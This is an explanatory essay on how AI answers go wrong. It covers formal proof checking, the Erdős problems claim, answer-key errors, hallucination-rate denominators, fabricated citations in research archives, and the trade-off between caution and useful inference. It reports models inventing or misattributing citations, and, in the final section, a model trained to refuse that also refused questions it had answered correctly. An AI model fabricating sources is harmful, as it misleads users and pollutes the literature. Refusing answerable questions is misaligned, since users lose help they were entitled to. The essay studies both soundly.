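Some mathematical proofs cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, any two even numbers can be written as $2m$ and $2n$, where $m$ and $n$ are integers, so their sum, $2(m + n)$, is also even. Testing individual pairs could never establish this for all of them. People or AI systems can write such a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of how persuasive the wording is.

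A model may recall some steps of a proof from published work, adapt others from another branch of mathematics and reach the rest by trial and error. Where the steps came from doesn't affect whether the proof is valid or whether Lean accepts it, even if every step began as a guess.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone defined "even" to cover every whole number, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. The proof would be valid, but not about even numbers in the usual sense. To catch this, people have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading a long proof.

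### The Erdős problems that were already solved

Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted the post. The site listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution.

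The solutions were well supported, since mathematicians had already published the proofs. The mistake was about their origin, and exposing it took someone who knew the literature, because checking the mathematics again would not have revealed it. One person's records did not include the published solutions, and the announcement wrongly presented the problems as previously unsolved. A user of OLMoTrace might make a similar mistake by treating a missing match as proof that an answer was original.

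Finding the papers was still useful, because the catalogue had missed them. It is also easier to show that a result is old than that it is new. One earlier paper is enough to show that it is old, but a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong sources or used the wrong terms. Even a model that writes out a proof without searching might be recalling a paper from its training text, though none of this means that models can only retrieve.

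### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests of language models compare each answer with a key, and keys contain mistakes. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5 per cent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.5 per cent for MMLU. If 5 per cent of a key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score 95 per cent. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, because it has either memorised them or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

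*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, supplied by experts. The model could search the literature and run calculations, and it got the right final answer to 49 of them. It could not have copied these answers from a published key, but it may have recalled or looked up the methods.

An unpublished answer key can still contain mistakes. If a model's answer differs from the key, someone has to recheck the calculation to find out which is wrong. Experts inspected 88 of Islam and colleagues' questions that at least one of two leading models had apparently got wrong, and found faulty keys for only two.

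Rechecking only the disagreements saves time, but it can miss errors. If the model and the human solver make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody rechecks them. A faulty derivation can also produce a correct final answer if two errors cancel out, and comparing final answers would not reveal the errors.

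## What the distinction changes for reliability

Few users can check every answer with a proof, an experiment or an original record. Knowing how an answer is likely to go wrong helps them choose the check it most needs.

| Kind of answer | How it fails | What warns of the failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition applied to a changed problem | The model solves the familiar version, as when it mentions a horse called Friday in the Monday riddle. | The answer fits the usual problem better than the one in the prompt. | Ask what differs from the usual version, and redo the calculation from the details given. |
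| Transfer where a relation does not carry over | The model predicts that cars will speed up to 200 km/h because water would. | The conclusion needs an assumption that is false in the target, such as constant density. | Check that assumption, then test the prediction. |
| Guess about an unknown fact | The model supplies a plausible birthday. | The subject is obscure, and repeated answers differ. | Let the model abstain, or look the fact up. |
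| Strongly learned falsehood | The model credits Einstein with the remark about insanity. | Very little, because the answers agree and the model appears certain. | Find the original record, not another copy of the claim. |

A remedy that works for one kind of error may fail on another. Asking again can expose a guessed birthday but probably not the error about the Einstein quotation. Letting the model abstain won't catch that error either if the model shows no uncertainty. A web search might find a birth record, but for the quotation it might return the same pages the model learned from. A calculator wouldn't fix the wrong speed for the cars, because the model chose the wrong equation.

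Users usually can't tell in advance which kind of answer they will get, but the question offers clues. The model is more likely to guess when asked about a little-known name, and more likely to misapply a familiar solution when a famous puzzle contains an odd detail.

Some false claims that a model has learned strongly were true when it learned them. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, warn that models can give outdated health advice because medical recommendations change after training. The age of the training data is the warning sign for these errors, and the remedy is to look for newer guidance.

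### One set of errors, several rates

Published hallucination rates can help people choose a model, but a rate means little without its denominator. The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

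This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The table shows this rate and two more familiar ones for four invented models, each asked 100 questions and giving no partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
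|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| B after learning 30 more facts | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| C | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 17% | 1% |

Model B learned the answers to 30 questions it used to decline. It makes exactly as many mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Model C has the lowest hallucination rate but is almost useless. The second-last column shows how often a user should distrust an answer, and on that measure C does no better than the original B.

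The real results contain similar contrasts. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the November 2026 results with 79 per cent of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 out of the 21 it doesn't get right, or 57 per cent.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4.2 per cent, among models that answer at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. Carbon's net score is at most 64, so it can't have answered much more than 65 per cent of questions correctly. It therefore gave about two wrong answers per 100 questions.

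Fable's hallucination rate is nearly 14 times Carbon's, but per 100 questions it makes about ten more mistakes and gets at least a dozen more answers right. Which model is better depends on how much a mistake matters. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable would score about 43, and Carbon would beat it by getting just over half the questions right.

Even specialists can confuse denominators. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) correctly explains that the hallucination rate covers only questions a model couldn't answer. But its summary says that GPT-5.5 (86 per cent in June) hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2 (28 per cent). In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as getting 57 per cent of questions right, which implies about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. If GLM-5.2 got 30 per cent right (an assumed figure), it gave about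 20 wrong answers, so GPT-5.5 gave less than twice as many.

Model C also has a real counterpart. In June 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. Artificial Analysis measured this on an earlier version of the test. A model that small can't have been able to answer many of the questions correctly, so it probably declined nearly all of them.

Recall has improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test began in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The highest accuracy rose from 57 per cent in April 2026 to 79 per cent now, even though the current version drops questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the scores, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across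 86 models.

### When the model has to cite its sources

AA-Omniscience tests whether short answers are true, while *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether longer answers are supported. The *HALLUHARD* benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

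An automated judge then breaks the answers into single claims and reads the cited sources. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the test SimpleQA but said the test covered facts that change over time, which its designers had deliberately avoided.

The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models of early 2026, both since replaced by newer versions.

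| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The first three rows give the share of checked claims that failed. The programming row gives the share of responses that contained at least one invented package, function or argument, so the average mixes two denominators. Neither denominator matches the one in AA-Omniscience, so Carbon's 4 per cent and Opus's 30 per cent don't show that one model is seven times more reliable than the other.

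A failure rate per claim can also make a long answer look more reliable than it is. If each claim has a 30 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, an answer with five claims has no failures only $0.7^5 \approx 17$ per cent of the time. Real failures probably cluster, so the share of answers without any would be higher.

However, the figures without search overstate how often the models were wrong about the world, because a true statement with a misremembered reference counts as a hallucination. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with people on 88 per cent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent.

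Search mostly solved the problem of nonexistent sources, cutting these failures on the research questions from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-thinking. It was less successful at making claims match their sources. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent for Opus, but only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the papers. The models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so better tools might remove some of these errors.

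A separate experiment used 350 short questions about obscure facts and things that don't exist. Models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. An obscure real title may have appeared in training just often enough to encourage a guess. This resembles the Karpathy example, where a familiar name suppressed "I don't know". A model can therefore pass a test made of invented names and still guess about real people.

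### Invented citations in models and in the literature

Studies of invented references seem to contradict each other. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44 per cent had expired, 34 per cent had weakened, 16 per cent persisted and 6 per cent had grown stronger.

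One of the expired findings is from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. Some other models still invent them. The label "expired" alone wouldn't guarantee that fake citations are rare, since a fifth of the original rate would still be 11 per cent. But Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rates are at or near zero.

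*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references entered four large archives in 2025. The researchers searched for each title in two academic databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting errors or missing records, so they counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. If 1.0 per cent of titles failed to match before and 1.4 per cent do now (invented figures), the estimated share of hallucinated references is 0.4 per cent. This method estimates the total but can't identify which references are fake.

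| Archive | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August, so the annual total is an estimate based on the trends continuing through December. Most affected papers contained only a few such references. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports the view that language models caused much of the increase, though the link is only a correlation.

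Both studies can be right, partly because they use different denominators. Queen and Zou measured how often a particular model invents a citation. The audit measured what ended up in the literature, where a small share can still be a large number. In PubMed Central, 0.27 per cent of about 3 million references is 8,140.

People's use of models can also grow faster than the models improve. Suppose researchers took 100,000 citations a year from models when 55 per cent were fake, and later took 2 million a year when 5 per cent were fake. Before any checking, the number of fake citations would rise from 55,000 to 100,000 a year, even though the share that were fake had fallen by a factor of 11.

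Timing also matters, because the audit covers papers up to August 2025, while the models that rarely invented citations came out in 2026. Another audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found fabricated references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Many papers published in early 2026 therefore reflect the tools of 2025. Topaz's team also lists paper mills and changes in journal indexing as possible causes of the increase. If newer models do invent fewer citations and researchers switch to them, the share of affected papers should eventually fall.

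Fake references already in the literature won't disappear when models improve. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3 per cent of those references remained in the published versions. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that publishers had not responded in 98.4 per cent of the biomedical papers Topaz's team identified.

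Fake references that go undetected can acquire an apparent source. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates records for references it can't match to a document. A model with web search could find such a record and repeat the reference without inventing anything. The audit may have missed these cases because it accepted a title if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it.

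Both citation studies also don't count cases where a model cites a real paper that doesn't support its claim. In HalluHard, this failure was far more common than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

### Whether accuracy and calibration are enough

How a model arrived at an answer may not matter in practice. A correct answer is just as useful if the model recalled it. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and its stated confidence matches its accuracy, a user can decide when to rely on it without knowing where its answers come from, much as doctors prescribe some drugs that work in trials without knowing exactly how they work.

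Accuracy and calibration are averages over the questions tested, so they can be the same for two models that make mistakes for different reasons. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions about medical guidelines, get 90 right and always state a confidence of 90 per cent. The first recalls the guidelines from its training text, and ten of them have changed since. The second looks up the current guidelines but misreads one in ten.

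| | Changed guidelines | Model that recalls | Model that looks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the test | 10 of 100 | 90% right, 90% confident | 90% right, 90% confident |
| Two years later | 30 of 100 | 70% right, 90% confident | 90% right, 90% confident |

Someone who knew the origin could predict this. They would also know to look for the first model's mistakes in the guidelines revised since its training, while the second model's mistakes could be anywhere.

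Testing both models' accuracy again on new guidelines would work, and any claim about where an answer comes from must eventually be tested through such predictions. But the new guidelines don't exist at the time of the first test, and the developer won't think to test revisions without suspecting that they matter. Considering where the answers come from gives the developer a reason to suspect this.

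There is plenty of evidence that a model's score on one test can be a poor guide to how it does on different work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its own capabilities index. However, this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the shortfall from how the models reach their answers.

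Predictions based on an output's origin have also become outdated. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that a failure shared by several obsolete models is more interesting than their scores, because it may point to a fundamental limitation. Many such failures turned out to be temporary. The outdated findings in Queen and Zou include difficulty counting letters and doing arithmetic in unusual bases, which researchers had offered as evidence of how models work.

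The findings that only weakened, such as invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects, give more support to explanations based on origin. The theory of rules and arbitrary facts would roughly predict this, since a model can get every sum right with one good procedure but has to store each package name separately. Fabricated citations fit the theory less well. Paper titles are arbitrary too, yet the citation finding expired, perhaps because models learned to search or abstain.

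For a stable task where users soon find out whether answers were right, measuring accuracy and calibration is probably enough. Knowing how the model produced an answer becomes more useful when conditions are likely to change or mistakes take years to surface. Even then, people can often get only a rough idea, because the tools for looking inside models remain unreliable. A rough idea can still help. For example, someone who knows only that a model answers medical questions from memory has a reason to check the date of the guidelines.

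### What caution costs

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying less, but it may then stop offering useful predictions as well. In *Calling the AI bluff*, a study by the company Earn an Honest Dollar, 16 models had to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages. Some details were missing, and each page contained a decoy, such as an old price. Without special instructions, the models filled in 70.7 per cent of the missing details. A short instruction to return an empty value for anything not on the page, and not to guess, reduced this to 20.2 per cent.

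Each model did the task once, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction forbade guessing and gave the models something to write instead, so either part could explain the improvement. The percentages cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't measure whether the models became more likely to overlook details that were there. Copying a price requires no extrapolation, so this task provides little evidence about how the instruction affects inferences.

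Other evidence suggests that caution has drawbacks. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it was likely to get wrong, it also refused many it had previously answered correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that improving safety can reduce accuracy. But neither source measures whether caution makes models withhold new ideas, which is different from refusing to state known facts.

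A simple calculation shows how this drawback could arise. Suppose a model could make 100 claims: 60 recalled facts, each 95 per cent likely to be right; 20 inferences, each 60 per cent likely; and 20 guesses, each 10 per cent likely. Suppose also that its confidence in each claim matches these probabilities and that it states only claims above a chosen confidence threshold.

| Threshold | Right claims stated | Wrong claims stated | Sound inferences withheld |
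|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| 50% | 69 | 11 | 0 |
| 75% | 57 | 3 | 12 |

The lower threshold is worth using, since it removes 18 errors and only two lucky guesses. The higher one removes eight more errors but also every sound inference. In practice, a model's confidence doesn't match these probabilities so exactly. If its confidence in a good new inference is as low as its confidence in a guess, no threshold will keep the inference and remove the guess. That could easily happen if confidence is measured by whether the model's answers agree, because an open question can have many good answers.

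Written reasoning might help a model tell them apart, but the evidence is mixed. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned first, especially about obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

Current benchmarks also give developers little reason to protect inferences. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, and HalluHard checks only claims that come with a reference. If a model worked out how fast a queue will grow on a road that opened last week, no source would contain the answer. HalluHard would count the claim as a hallucination if the model cited a source that doesn't state it, and wouldn't score the claim if the model cited nothing.

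A model can share an inference without hallucinating if it presents the inference as a possibility rather than a fact. For example, it can write that traffic *may* behave like water in a pipe, state the assumption about density, and suggest measuring the cars. But the wording has to match the strength of the evidence. A model that put "may" in every sentence would never hallucinate, but readers couldn't tell what it knew, such as a country's capital, from what it was guessing, such as a person's birthday.

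Training a model to avoid unsupported claims may also stop it from drawing sound conclusions. Researchers could measure this by giving a model facts from which some conclusions follow and others don't, then counting how many of the sound conclusions it stops drawing after the training.
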